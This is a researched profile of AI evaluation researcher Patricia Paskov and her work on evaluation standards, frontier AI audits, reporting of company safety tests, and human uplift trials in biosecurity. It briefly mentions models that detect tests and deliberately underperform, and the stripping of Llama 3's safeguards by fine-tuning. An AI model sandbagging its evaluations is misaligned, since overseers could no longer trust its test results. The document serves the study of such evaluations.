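# Patricia Paskov: career and research on evaluating frontier AI

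## From development economics to AI evaluation

Patricia Paskov is an economist by training who works on how to test advanced AI models and how to audit the companies that build them. She began in development policy, running field experiments with the World Bank and others. She later built machine learning models at the magazine publisher Condé Nast and researched AI evaluation at RAND, an American nonprofit research institution. By October 2026 she was Director of Standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI developers. MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, gives this title on its mentor page *Patricia Paskov & Miles Brundage (AVERI)*. She is also an adjunct at RAND, an affiliate of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and a doctoral candidate in engineering science at the University of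 Oxford.

### Tests, benchmarks and trials

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how it affects the people who use it. In *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, a talk about how RAND designs its tests, Kevin Wei (2025) ranked the methods by cost and realism, which rise together. Multiple-choice benchmarks rank lowest. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to score and compare models, usually many of them. MMLU, a well-known one, works much like a school exam. Next are tests in which the model writes its own answer, followed by long tasks with many intermediate steps that it works through alone or nearly alone. The most expensive and realistic method is the human uplift study, an experiment that measures how access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task.

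Most uplift studies are randomized controlled trials (RCTs). Researchers randomly assign participants to two groups, give one group the model, and set both groups the same task. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be similar on average in skill, motivation, and even traits nobody thought to measure. The difference between their average results therefore estimates the model's effect. If 40 percent of the people with the model complete a laboratory exercise and 30 percent of those without it do, the estimated uplift is ten percentage points, with a margin of error that shrinks as the groups grow. Benchmarks don't measure this effect, since a model may answer nearly every question in a virology exam and still be of little use to a novice in the laboratory.

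Governments want such results because they have to make decisions about AI, such as on export controls, with little direct view of the models. Wei advised evaluators to pick capabilities that officials already worry about and can act on. Wei also argued that officials learn very little from a score until someone ties it to a concrete account of how harm would happen. Another problem is that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, can add up to a large increase in capability without any one of them causing alarm.

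Developers run their own evaluations and publish many of the results in technical reports. In January 2026, Jeremy Kahn observed in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that customers and governments had to trust those reports, since nobody forced the companies to run the tests or to report them by a common standard. Paskov has worked on this problem since 2024, studying whether the tests are any good and who should do the checking.

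### From field trials to RAND

RAND lists three degrees for Paskov, all in economics: a bachelor's in applied economics from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, a master's from the Barcelona Graduate School of Economics and a research master's from the European University Institute.

She then worked as an analyst at the World Bank. According to the World Bank's *Patricia Paskov*, she designed and carried out impact evaluations, which are studies of what a program changed compared with what would have happened without it. She worked on these with the Bank's Development Impact Evaluation group and its Mind, Behavior, and Development Unit, and she contributed research to its Africa Gender Innovation Lab. Her work covered subjects from civil service reform to mental health, and she received team awards for it in 2020 and 2021. She also designed and managed large RCTs with the Bank and with Innovations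 for Poverty Action, a nonprofit that tests anti-poverty programs. According to RAND, the topics of these trials included financial inclusion, education and local governance.

Her list of publications includes the World Bank's *Ethiopia Gender Diagnostic Report* (2019) and "Responding to COVID-19 Through Surveys of Public Servants" (2020), an article by Christian Schuster and colleagues in *Public Administration Review*.

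Training in development economics carries over to AI evaluation more directly than the change of subject suggests. Someone who runs a trial of a savings program has to decide who counts as a participant, which outcome to measure, and what to do about people in the comparison group who get the treatment anyway. A trial of a chatbot requires the same decisions, and people in the comparison group can get the treatment by opening another browser tab.

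Paskov left development work gradually. On an undated personal page, she described three roles that she held at the same time. As an Athena AI Research Fellow, she worked on AI policy in international contexts and on a project red-teaming ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini (deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses). She was also a data scientist at Condé Nast, where she contributed to work on language models and experimentation. And she was still consulting for the World Bank, by then on the use of AI in civil services.

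By 2024 Paskov was writing on AI for RAND, beginning with a proposal for a European Union task force on evaluation standards. In November 2025, her profile page at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative listed her as a Technology and Security Policy Fellow at RAND. RAND has since combined its Technology and Security Policy Center and a sister center into a larger Center on AI, Security, and Technology, and credits her with helping to launch the new center's workstream on EU AI policy.

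Wei said the Technology and Security Policy Center had 70 to 100 people in May 2025, inside an institution of about 2,000, and described both it and the sister center as financially independent of industry. Its evaluation team mainly built tests of whether AI models could help someone cause biological harm, and studied how to build better tests in general, which people in the field call the science of evaluations. Most of Paskov's research is on the second. As of July 2026, RAND listed her research subjects as the science of evaluations, open questions in uplift studies, and autograders, which are AI models that mark the answers of other models.

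By then she also had several roles outside RAND. She chaired a working group on evaluation science at the EvalEval Coalition, co-founded the group NYC AI Governance & Safety, and joined the faculty of the International Programme on AI Evaluation. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, she has presented findings to audiences including the US Department of Defense, the EU AI Office and Microsoft Research.

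### Co-authors and shared papers

Paskov rarely publishes alone, and Kevin Wei is the most frequent of a few recurring co-authors. According to RAND, Wei was a fellow there from 2023 to 2025 and has been an adjunct technical analyst since, has degrees in law and computer science, and researches both AI law and the science of evaluations. Wei has also worked at the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced models, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kevin Wei*.

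Paskov and Wei have written at least four papers together. Paskov led two of them, including a 2025 list of suggested practices for testing general-purpose models. The other, *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), reports a set of interviews about uplift studies. Wei led a 2025 workshop paper with Stephen Guth and Gabriel Wu on the difficulties of evaluating AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps. Wei also led "Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency", which appeared at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main research conferences.

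A human baseline measures how well people do on a task, so that researchers can compare a model's score with it. The claim that a model beats experts is strong if the experts were good, had enough time and worked under the same conditions as the model, but it is nearly meaningless if they were a few tired volunteers. The paper came with recommendations and a reporting checklist, and RAND lists it on Paskov's profile under a title that puts those first. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that her research at ICML received a Spotlight Award in 2025, but doesn't name the paper. It was almost certainly the baselines paper, which is the only one from the main conference that RAND lists for her or for Wei.

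Michael J. Byun co-wrote the baselines paper and the list of testing practices. Sunishchal Dev, who also co-wrote the baselines paper, came to AI safety from data science. According to MATS, he was an evaluations scientist at RAND, where he led machine learning engineering, including work on building biological benchmarks, and he now tests models before release at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Ella Guest worked with Paskov on the uplift interviews and a biosecurity report. She also prepared the slides for a talk on evaluations that Wei gave in her place.

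That biosecurity report belongs to a smaller, more political strand of Paskov's work in 2025. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures*, published by RAND, presents perspectives from a side event at that year's AI Action Summit. Aurelia Attal-Juncqua wrote it with colleagues including Paskov and Guest. The other paper in this strand is "In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" Ben Bucknall wrote it with many coauthors, including Paskov as seventh author, and they presented it at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

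In both cases Paskov was one of many contributors. She had a more prominent part in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on the risks of general-purpose AI, where she led the section on resilience. Resilience here means a society's capacity to absorb harm from AI and recover from it, rather than prevent it. Mila, the Quebec AI institute, lists her among the report's several dozen authors.

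### The move to AVERI

Public profiles from mid-2026 differ on Paskov's main job. In July, RAND still listed her as a researcher. That month, she also described herself as a RAND researcher in her Foresight Institute profile, *Patricia Paskov*, and wrote that she would start a part-time doctorate at Oxford in the fall. By August, MATS's *Patricia Paskov (Trish)* listed her as Director of Standards at AVERI and an adjunct at RAND.

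The August page also had "Executive Director" in its header, but Miles Brundage, AVERI's co-founder, holds that post, and in October MATS listed each of them with a single title. Paskov was not among the six colleagues Brundage named in *The Launch of AVERI* when the organization launched on January 15, 2026. She therefore joined between mid-January and August, probably late in that period, though people don't always update their profiles promptly.

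Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after seven years there. Toward the end, he advised the company on how to prepare for human-level AI. The institute he set up is a think tank that works out what audits of AI companies should involve and tries to create demand for them. Apart from some pilot projects, it does not plan to conduct audits itself. Kahn reported that it had raised $7.5 million at launch, toward a goal of $13 million that would pay for 14 staff over two years.

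AVERI's funders include foundations, individual donors, some current and former employees of AI companies, and the AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer that writes its own standards and has an interest in auditors who can check compliance with them. Brundage disclosed that no donor provides a majority of the funding, and that Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab had offered AVERI free use of their models. These ties are weaker than those of an auditor that depends on fees from the company it audits, but they are still relevant because AVERI wants to set the rules on conflicts of interest.

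### What an audit would add

AVERI published its program on the day it launched, in a long paper with contributors from dozens of organizations, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's claims about safety and security, together with an evaluation of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors need deep, secure access to non-public information.

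Paskov is the fifth-listed author, under her Oxford affiliation, so she contributed to the plan before any profile placed her at AVERI. It is harder to tell how much she contributed. According to a note on the first page, each author contributed to one or more sections, and authors other than Brundage do not necessarily endorse every claim.

An audit covers more than an evaluation. Suppose a company reports that its new model refuses nearly all requests for help with a cyberattack. An outside evaluator can rerun the test on the public version of the model. An auditor would also want to know whether the company tested the same version that it sells, whether it ran other tests and left out the bad results, and who inside the company could have stopped the release. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to test one component and draw a conclusion about the whole. They add that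 a model can do harm without reaching the public, if the company uses it internally or a thief copies it. They therefore insist on auditing companies as well as models, and Brundage made this case again in a podcast conversation, *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026).

Audits can vary widely in how much they establish, so the paper defines four AI Assurance Levels. The first matches the best current practice: outsiders test particular systems and rely heavily on what the company tells them. The authors recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. At the second level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and examine risks across the whole organization. The authors want the leading companies to reach this level soon. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, technically or organizationally.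 At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Kahn compares this level of assurance to what an international treaty would need.

Two other parts of the proposal depend on the science of evaluations. Auditors should choose their own measures rather than confirm the company's, and they must make sure that a test measures what it is meant to measure, under conditions that resemble real use. Audit reports should also state their assumptions and expire when those no longer hold, because a model or the software around it can change within days. Both demands are reasonable but hard to meet with current evaluation methods, which helps explain why an auditing institute would hire a testing specialist to run its standards work.

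Demand for audits is growing faster than the standards for them. Illinois has become the first US state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (the law firm Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). A couple of months earlier, two journalists had doubted that the field was ready. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported open questions about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence, and Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, found that AI systems were changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

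Supporters of audits often point to accounting. The advocacy group Transparency Coalition, in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, expects AI auditors to act much like financial accounting firms. But financial audits can fail, as they did at Enron. After that and similar scandals, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that inspects auditors. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to set up a similar body for AI.

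In the meantime, the existing rules are sparse. AVERI is a founding member of the AI Evaluator Forum, and some of its staff helped write the forum's first standard, AEF-1. At the launch, Brundage called it a "bronze standard" and said the field needed a gold one, detailed enough to specify, for example, when a company must let auditors see how it trained a model and whether auditors should work on company laptops. Nine months later, Paskov and Brundage's list of sample projects for MATS fellows still included standards for access, audit governance and conflicts of interest.

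## An EU task force and a list of good testing practices

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to evaluate their general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, meaning models that can do many different tasks, if those models pose systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. In 2024 no other jurisdiction required such tests, and nobody had written standards for them. In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024), Paskov, Berglund and colleagues proposed four requirements for a good evaluation, and a task force of independent researchers to turn them into standards and keep the standards up to date.

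After a bad test result, the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the European Commission, could demand safety measures, take a model off the market or, in extreme cases, fine the company. The authors wrote partly for the people then drafting the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. RAND reissued the paper in 2025 under the names of Paskov, Lisa Soder and Everett Smith.

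### What makes an evaluation good

Internal validity is the degree to which a result is true within the test and not a product of faulty method. It is often low in benchmarks. Rewording the questions or changing the format can shift scores substantially, which suggests that the scores partly measure the wording. Even with the wording fixed, Kamilė Lukošiūtė got noisy results from ten runs of GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. Paskov and colleagues therefore want standards for sample sizes, random seeds and statistical tests, and evidence that the test questions were not in the training data.

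A made-up example shows why sample size matters. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. If the questions are a random sample of all possible questions, the standard error of the score (roughly, how far it would typically miss the model's true success rate) is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 100, or about 4.9 percentage points. A second model scores 66 percent. The standard error of the difference is about 6.8 points, which is larger than the six-point gap, so the scores are weak evidence that the second model is better. With 500 questions, the same percentages would only just pass the usual test of statistical significance. Comparing the answers question by question can be more sensitive. If the second model correctly answered every one of the 100 questions that the first did, plus six more, that would be fairly good evidence of a real difference. But readers can't make that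 comparison if the developer publishes only the totals.

External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test. It includes construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. The authors give Llama 3 as an example of failure. Meta tested whether the model would comply with harmful requests, but Llama 3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and remove its safeguards with a little further training. Its refusals are therefore weak evidence about the harm it could do. The authors want evaluators to define the risk first, consult experts on it, and try hard to draw out what the model can do, for example by fine-tuning it or giving it tools. Evaluators should also document how their test differs from real conditions.

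An evaluation is reproducible if people who repeat it with the same data, code, methods and conditions get consistent results. The authors say reproducibility is neglected but don't cite a particular failure. They suggest that evaluators release data and code securely and record the details of each run, including the hardware. They accept that some evaluations may be impossible to reproduce, as long as evaluators justify it.

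Their last requirement is portability, so that different organizations can run the same evaluation on their own systems without much extra engineering. The Act creates a need for this because the company, the AI Office and independent experts acting for the Office may all run tests. In 2024 they had few shared tools. One was Inspect, the testing software of the UK's AI Safety Institute. The authors propose "plug and play" software that works with any model and does not leak private information about the model or the test.

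The abstract of *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* for a 2024 workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, lists only three requirements: robustness, reproducibility of results and interoperability. The working paper seems to have split robustness into the two kinds of validity, which was an improvement. Meta's test of Llama 3 could have measured the tested version flawlessly and still have been a poor guide to what happened after release.

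### A standing body

Fixed standards would soon go out of date because benchmark questions leak into training data over time, models sometimes gain abilities abruptly, and new ways of causing harm appear. The authors thought rigid rules could even do damage by holding back better methods. They wanted a task force to publish updated standards regularly, perhaps every twelve months or whenever an official alert about a risk called for it.

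The paper considers placing the task force within one of two advisory bodies that the Act establishes, but doesn't choose between them. The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts already had the legal task of helping to develop evaluation methods, and its members must be independent of industry. The Advisory Forum can set up subgroups and admits people from AI companies. The European standards body CEN also has a permanent seat on the Forum, and its cooperation agreement with the International Organization for Standardization might make it easier for EU standards to spread.

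The task force would write standards, vet outside evaluators, and audit evaluations by companies, third parties and the AI Office itself. It's hard to see how an advisory body could do that alone. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), even the full panel can request information about a model only if a third of its members agree, and the AI Office can refuse the request.

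The proposal therefore relies heavily on commitments from the companies. They would share their models' benchmark scores and answers, describe how they drew out the models' abilities, and report how many staff hours the testing took. They would also give the task force deep access, including to the models' internal workings, to versions without safety measures, and to the training data or at least a description of it. Paskov and colleagues recognized that this could expose trade secrets, and suggested protections such as secure rooms on the companies' premises and the kind of confidentiality agreements that auditors sign in other industries.

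### Assumptions and ways to fail

The authors say that the proposal rests on four assumptions:

1. Well-made standards can support risk assessment, risk mitigation and AI governance.
2. Standards gain legitimacy and impact when they come from institutions that can mandate them.
3. A dedicated task force that brings the various parties together will produce better standards than many separate, uncoordinated exchanges.
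4. The benefits to governance and public safety outweigh the costs.

The fourth is close to being the conclusion. The paper does not estimate the benefits or costs, and suggests that later researchers do so using surveys, forecasts and impact evaluations. This would be difficult for a single task force covering the whole EU, because no part of the EU would be without it for comparison.

They warned that the task force might struggle to hire good people, because industry pays more and public hiring is slow, and they recommended better salaries and more flexible recruitment. Conflict-of-interest rules and the need for consensus might also make it move too slowly, so they proposed letting it design its own procedures instead of inheriting them from government or industry.

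Standards could also make things worse in two ways. They create work for evaluators, which could drive newcomers out of a field that is short of talent and discourage experiments with new methods. They could also create a false sense of security, especially since it would be hard to tell whether they were working. The authors offer no direct remedy for either problem, but they list other approaches that might complement or replace the task force, such as regulating outcomes, forcing companies to share more information, paying for shared testing infrastructure, and rewarding people who find risks. They mention regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the body that oversees it, only in passing as a common problem. It deserved more attention because the proposal might have put AI companies on the task force.

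### The 2025 list

Six months later, *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), by Paskov, Byun, Kevin Wei and Toby Webster, focused on the tests themselves rather than on institutions. According to RAND, it compiles practices that may promote internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, drawing on fields that include statistics, psychology, economics and biology. The stated aims do not include portability. The paper has suggestions for benchmarks and human uplift studies, as well as others that apply to many kinds of evaluation.

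The list covers the four stages of an evaluation in order: design, implementation, execution and documentation. Roughly, evaluators decide what to measure, build the test, run it, and record what they did so that others can judge it. The order is useful because some mistakes can't be fixed later. If nobody saved the settings of a run, for example, careful documentation afterward won't make it reproducible.

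*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) describes the list as a checklist and picks out several of its items on reporting. One is to preregister the analysis, which means writing down before the test how the results will be analyzed. An evaluator who runs a benchmark under five settings and only then decides which one counts can get almost any answer within the range. Other items are to specify the prompting techniques and compute budget, since a model may do much better with careful instructions or more computing power, and to give baseline scores for comparison, such as a human baseline.

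### What the EU adopted

The EU finished its code of practice in July 2025. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes evaluations with "high scientific and technical rigour" as having internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Paskov's list has the same three aims, and some of the code's wording is close to that of the task force paper. This doesn't establish that the drafters borrowed from her, because the terms are common in the social sciences and the paper's definition of reproducibility relied on a 2019 report by the US National Academies.

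The Code's examples of good practice also overlap with the paper's: adequate statistical power, repeated runs under varied conditions, and keeping test data out of training. The Code goes further on deception, because it covers models that detect a test and deliberately underperform. But most of its examples are general. It lists "large enough sample sizes" without giving a number, so someone still has to decide whether 100 questions are enough.

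Companies that sign the Code must also try hard to bring out a model's full abilities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the effort should match what likely misusers could manage and how people will use the model. Independent evaluators must also assess the model, unless the company has shown that the model is as safe as an earlier one or the company cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. The institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) explains that these evaluators should get access to the model's internal workings and to the versions with the fewest safety measures. Paskov and her coauthors wanted similar access for their task force. Lighter tests during development are exempt from the detailed requirements.

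Signing is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act, which CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls a strong incentive to sign. The Commission began enforcing the Act's rules on these models on August 2, 2026.

The task force does not seem to exist. In June 2026 the Commission appointed the two bodies that could host it, as it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). One of them, the Scientific Panel, advises on evaluation methods as part of its work, but the Commission mentions no separate group for evaluation standards in its account of the panel. The panel's 60 experts include Miles Brundage of AVERI and Lukošiūtė, whose noisy benchmark runs the paper cited, but not Paskov. The Commission also describes a "Signatory Taskforce", a group of companies that have signed the Code, chaired by the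 AI Office. Its purpose is to help those companies apply the Code consistently, not to have independent researchers set the standards.

Keeping the rules current is still a problem. When the Code came out, the chairs who had led the drafting of its safety chapter asked the Commission to review it regularly, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Paskov and her coauthors had suggested twelve months. In the same statement, which accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs also warned of the hiring problem predicted in the task force paper. They said the AI Office needed many more technical staff and should pay and recruit more like the UK's AI Security Institute.

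Meanwhile, several other groups have published guidance. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government testing bodies, published best practices for automated evaluations in July 2026. For the special difficulties of testing AI agents, it refers readers to four documents by four different groups. The proposed task force was meant to improve on roughly this kind of uncoordinated process, though nobody has shown that it would have done better.

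### How companies report their tests

STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed, addresses the narrower question of whether companies' reports on their safety tests give outsiders enough detail to judge the tests. Its first version covers benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. They cited both of Paskov's papers, the first on the lack of widely used standards and the second as earlier work on the subject.

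The standard has 28 criteria, covering the threat behind a test, how testers prompted the model, how graders scored it, the results, the comparison with people, and the conclusions. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the company can show it to an independent body and publish that body's confirmation. The criteria measure only the quality of the reporting, so a company could do well on them by perfectly describing a bad test.

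Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report met 16 of 23 criteria in part or in full. Individual tests did much worse:

| Report | Most criteria met, at least in part, for any one test |
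|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

No report met the other seven criteria. None included a sample question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or a statement of what evidence would overturn the company's conclusions.

These gaps can change how a result looks. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent on a virology test with one correct answer per question. The test's makers later used their harder version, which requires the model to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent to o1's 35. The easier format may have hidden a real improvement in a dangerous skill. Google DeepMind compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them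 on the rest, although the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test.

Anthropic's report included a private 33-question test of bioweapons knowledge but gave no example question. With so few questions, a score of 60 percent would have a standard error of about 8.5 percentage points.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Its three authors also helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that the grading involved judgment. To limit the effect of that judgment, two of them graded most of the tests separately, all three settled disagreements together, and they invited the companies to object. They chose reports that were among the most detailed of their time, so the average developer probably did worse. The companies had published all three reports before STREAM existed, and have since replaced the models, so the results can't show whether the standard changed anyone's reporting.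 The comparison also didn't cover uplift studies, for which STREAM offers only preliminary guidance in an appendix.

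## What 16 researchers said about trials of AI's effect on people

Human uplift studies test whether a model helps people do a task, which a benchmark doesn't show even when a company reports it in full. The results can differ sharply from what a benchmark suggests. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. That summer, for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks that model the building of a virus from its genetic sequence. Among the 77 people with access to leading AI models, 4 completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet.

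The type of task matters a lot. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it on computer-based biology problems. Models alone often did even better, so the novices were not getting the models' best answers.

Developers use such trials when they decide how to release a model. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes several trials in which participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group had the internet, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefense experts graded the plans, and those from people with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and had far fewer critical failures. Anthropic released that model with stronger protections as a precaution, because it could no longer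 rule out, based on its evaluations, that the model could help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons. In April 2026, Anthropic listed two uplift trials among the biological-risk tests of Claude Mythos Preview.

For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked people who run these trials what goes wrong with them. It is the closest of Paskov's AI papers to her field trials in development economics. Paskov and colleagues published a first version in RAND's working paper series in March and revised it in May. Papers in that series may not have been formally peer reviewed.

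### The interviews

The interview study began with a Google Scholar search that found 106 articles, only 10 of which reported experiments comparing people with and without access to a language model. The team contacted the people who wrote those 10 articles, researchers at AI companies that had reported uplift studies, and others whom two senior co-authors suggested, and asked each interviewee for more names. In all, the team approached 53 people and interviewed 16, in July and August 2025.

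The interviewees discussed 16 studies, 15 of them RCTs. Six were mainly about biology, and seven tried in some way to measure the worst that an attacker could do with a model. The median study had 110 participants, the smallest fewer than 20 and the largest nearly 5,000. The researchers did not expect to publish three of the studies, for proprietary or security reasons, so a review of published work would have missed them.

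Two people coded each transcript, labeling its passages by topic, and nobody coded an interview they had conducted. The authors did not calculate how often the coders agreed, because they aimed to interpret what people said rather than count it. This is common in qualitative research, but it means readers cannot judge how much the findings depend on who read the transcripts.

Later interviews raised few new problems, so the list is probably fairly complete for the people the authors could reach. But 14 of the 16 worked at US institutions, and only one worked at an AI company, although the authors tried several times to recruit more. The researchers who run trials for release decisions are therefore mostly missing from the sample.

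### Nine challenges

Paskov and colleagues sorted the problems by the kind of validity they threaten. The 2024 task force paper had treated construct validity as part of external validity. The interview study treats it as a separate category, because researchers need to know what they are measuring before they ask whether AI caused a change in it. This arrangement is better, since a trial can assign programmers to groups perfectly and still measure the wrong thing, such as how fast they type.

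The authors also rated how specific each challenge is to language models, on a scale of one to three stars:

| Challenge | Validity at risk | Specific to language models |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks cover only some of the ways to reach a goal | Construct | ★ |
| Choosing the control group's tools | Construct | ★★ |
| The model changes during the study | Construct, internal | ★★★ |
| Control participants use AI or learn from people who do | Internal | ★★ |
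| Participants' expectations affect their results | Internal, external | ★★ |
| Participants differ in their skill with AI | Internal, external | ★★ |
| The right participants are hard to recruit | External | ★ |
| Secrecy limits what researchers report | External | ★ |
| Results may not apply to later models or times | External | ★ |

These ratings are the authors' judgment. In March they described three challenges as distinct to language models: changing models, the choice of control group, and control participants' easy access to AI. By May only changing models had the top rating, although the interviews were the same.

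### What the trial measures

A trial can cover only a few of the ways that someone might do harm. If AI doesn't help people with one route to a weapon, it may still help with another. The laboratory trial, for instance, left out acquiring materials and setting up a lab, and Hong and colleagues caution against concluding from it that novices could carry out a whole project with AI.

The choice of control group determines what "uplift" means. Some studies give the control group basic internet search, while others provide human experts or other software. Suppose 20 percent of novices complete a task without AI, 35 percent with last year's model and 40 percent with the new one. The new model's uplift is 20 points over no AI, which measures how much AI has changed what novices can do, but only 5 points over its predecessor, which measures what the new release adds. Reporting only the second figure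 would hide the total effect of a series of small improvements, which one interviewee called a "boiling frog" problem.

Internet access is no longer a simple control condition, because search engines now show AI answers. Hong and colleagues had to block those answers along with the chatbots, which gave them a clean comparison, but with a version of the internet that few people still use.

People willing to work without AI are also becoming difficult to find. In a February update on its trials with software developers, METR (2026) reported that more of them were refusing to take part for this reason. The developers chose their own tasks, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. AI probably helps most on these tasks, so the trial probably underestimated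 its effect. METR estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18 percent for developers from its earlier study and 4 percent for new recruits, but neither figure was clearly different from zero, and METR considers the data only very weak evidence about the size of the effect. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which likely made the problem worse. None of the nine challenges quite covers this reluctance to work without AI, perhaps because the interviews took place before it became severe.

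### Keeping the comparison fair

Companies often update their models without announcing it. One interviewee, who was designing a cybersecurity study, noticed that a model had started refusing more requests, and the team could no longer use the earlier version. The interviewee said that if this happens partway through a three-month trial, the results are no longer comparable.

How much an update harms a trial depends on who receives it. If only some participants in the AI group get the new version, the group no longer receives the same treatment, which threatens internal validity. If the whole group gets it at once, the comparison with the control group may still be fair, but the result describes a changing product rather than a particular model. The organizers of the laboratory trial chose this second approach, adding GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week.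 The trial therefore measured the effect of access to the leading models of summer 2025, and it can't show how much any one of them contributed.

The control group is another weak point, because its members may have AI on their phones or pick up AI advice from classmates or colleagues in the treatment group.

Suppose 40 percent of people succeed at a task with AI and 20 percent succeed without it, a true effect of 20 percentage points. If a quarter of the control group secretly uses AI and gets the same benefit, the control group's success rate rises to 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 20 = 25 percent, and the measured effect shrinks to 15 points. In a safety test, underestimating the effect is the dangerous error because it makes the model look less helpful to an attacker than it is.

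The smaller effect is also harder to detect. A trial needs about 80 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20-point difference at the usual level of statistical significance, and about 150 per group for a 15-point difference. Half of the studies the interviewees described had 110 participants or fewer in total, though a study can use fewer people if it records detailed scores instead of pass or fail.

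Tight restrictions can keep cheating rare. Hong and colleagues gave participants laptops and phones, blocked AI on the devices and the network, and barred them from studying the tasks at home. In exit surveys, 4 of the 76 people in the control group said they had occasionally used AI, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. But such restrictions make a trial less like real life. A study of office workers over several months would be more realistic but much harder to police.

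Participants also know whether they have AI, which may affect how hard they try or how far they trust its answers. Researchers can at least keep the graders from knowing who had AI. In the laboratory trial, participants submitted samples under code names, and the staff mixed samples from both groups before assessing them. Over the eight weeks, people with AI still came to think that it helped them less, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped. Such expectations distort an estimate of what the model can do, but they are part of how people really use it, so whether they are a flaw depends on the purpose of the study.

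### Other people and later models

The interviewee from an AI company said that complete beginners might gain little from a model but might succeed after six months of learning to use such tools. Paskov and colleagues say that differences in skill also threaten internal validity if one group happens to be more skilled than the other. Random assignment makes a large imbalance unlikely except in small trials. The bigger problem is knowing which users a result applies to.

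Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training in using AI before assigning them to groups. But 40 percent of the people with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose what had gone wrong. People who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so more practice of the same kind might not have helped much. Still, one of the trial's authors, writing for METR, warned that trials like this could underestimate what a model can do in the real world, where users have longer to learn and other companies build tools around it.

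Researchers studying misuse cannot recruit actual attackers, so they use students or professionals, whose motives and constraints are different. Cost can also limit recruitment. One interviewee studied legal work with law students because practicing lawyers were too expensive.

Readers often can't tell how far a result applies, because companies leave out details for security or commercial reasons. One interviewee, describing the uplift studies in companies' model reports, asked, "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?" The answer could completely change what the result means.

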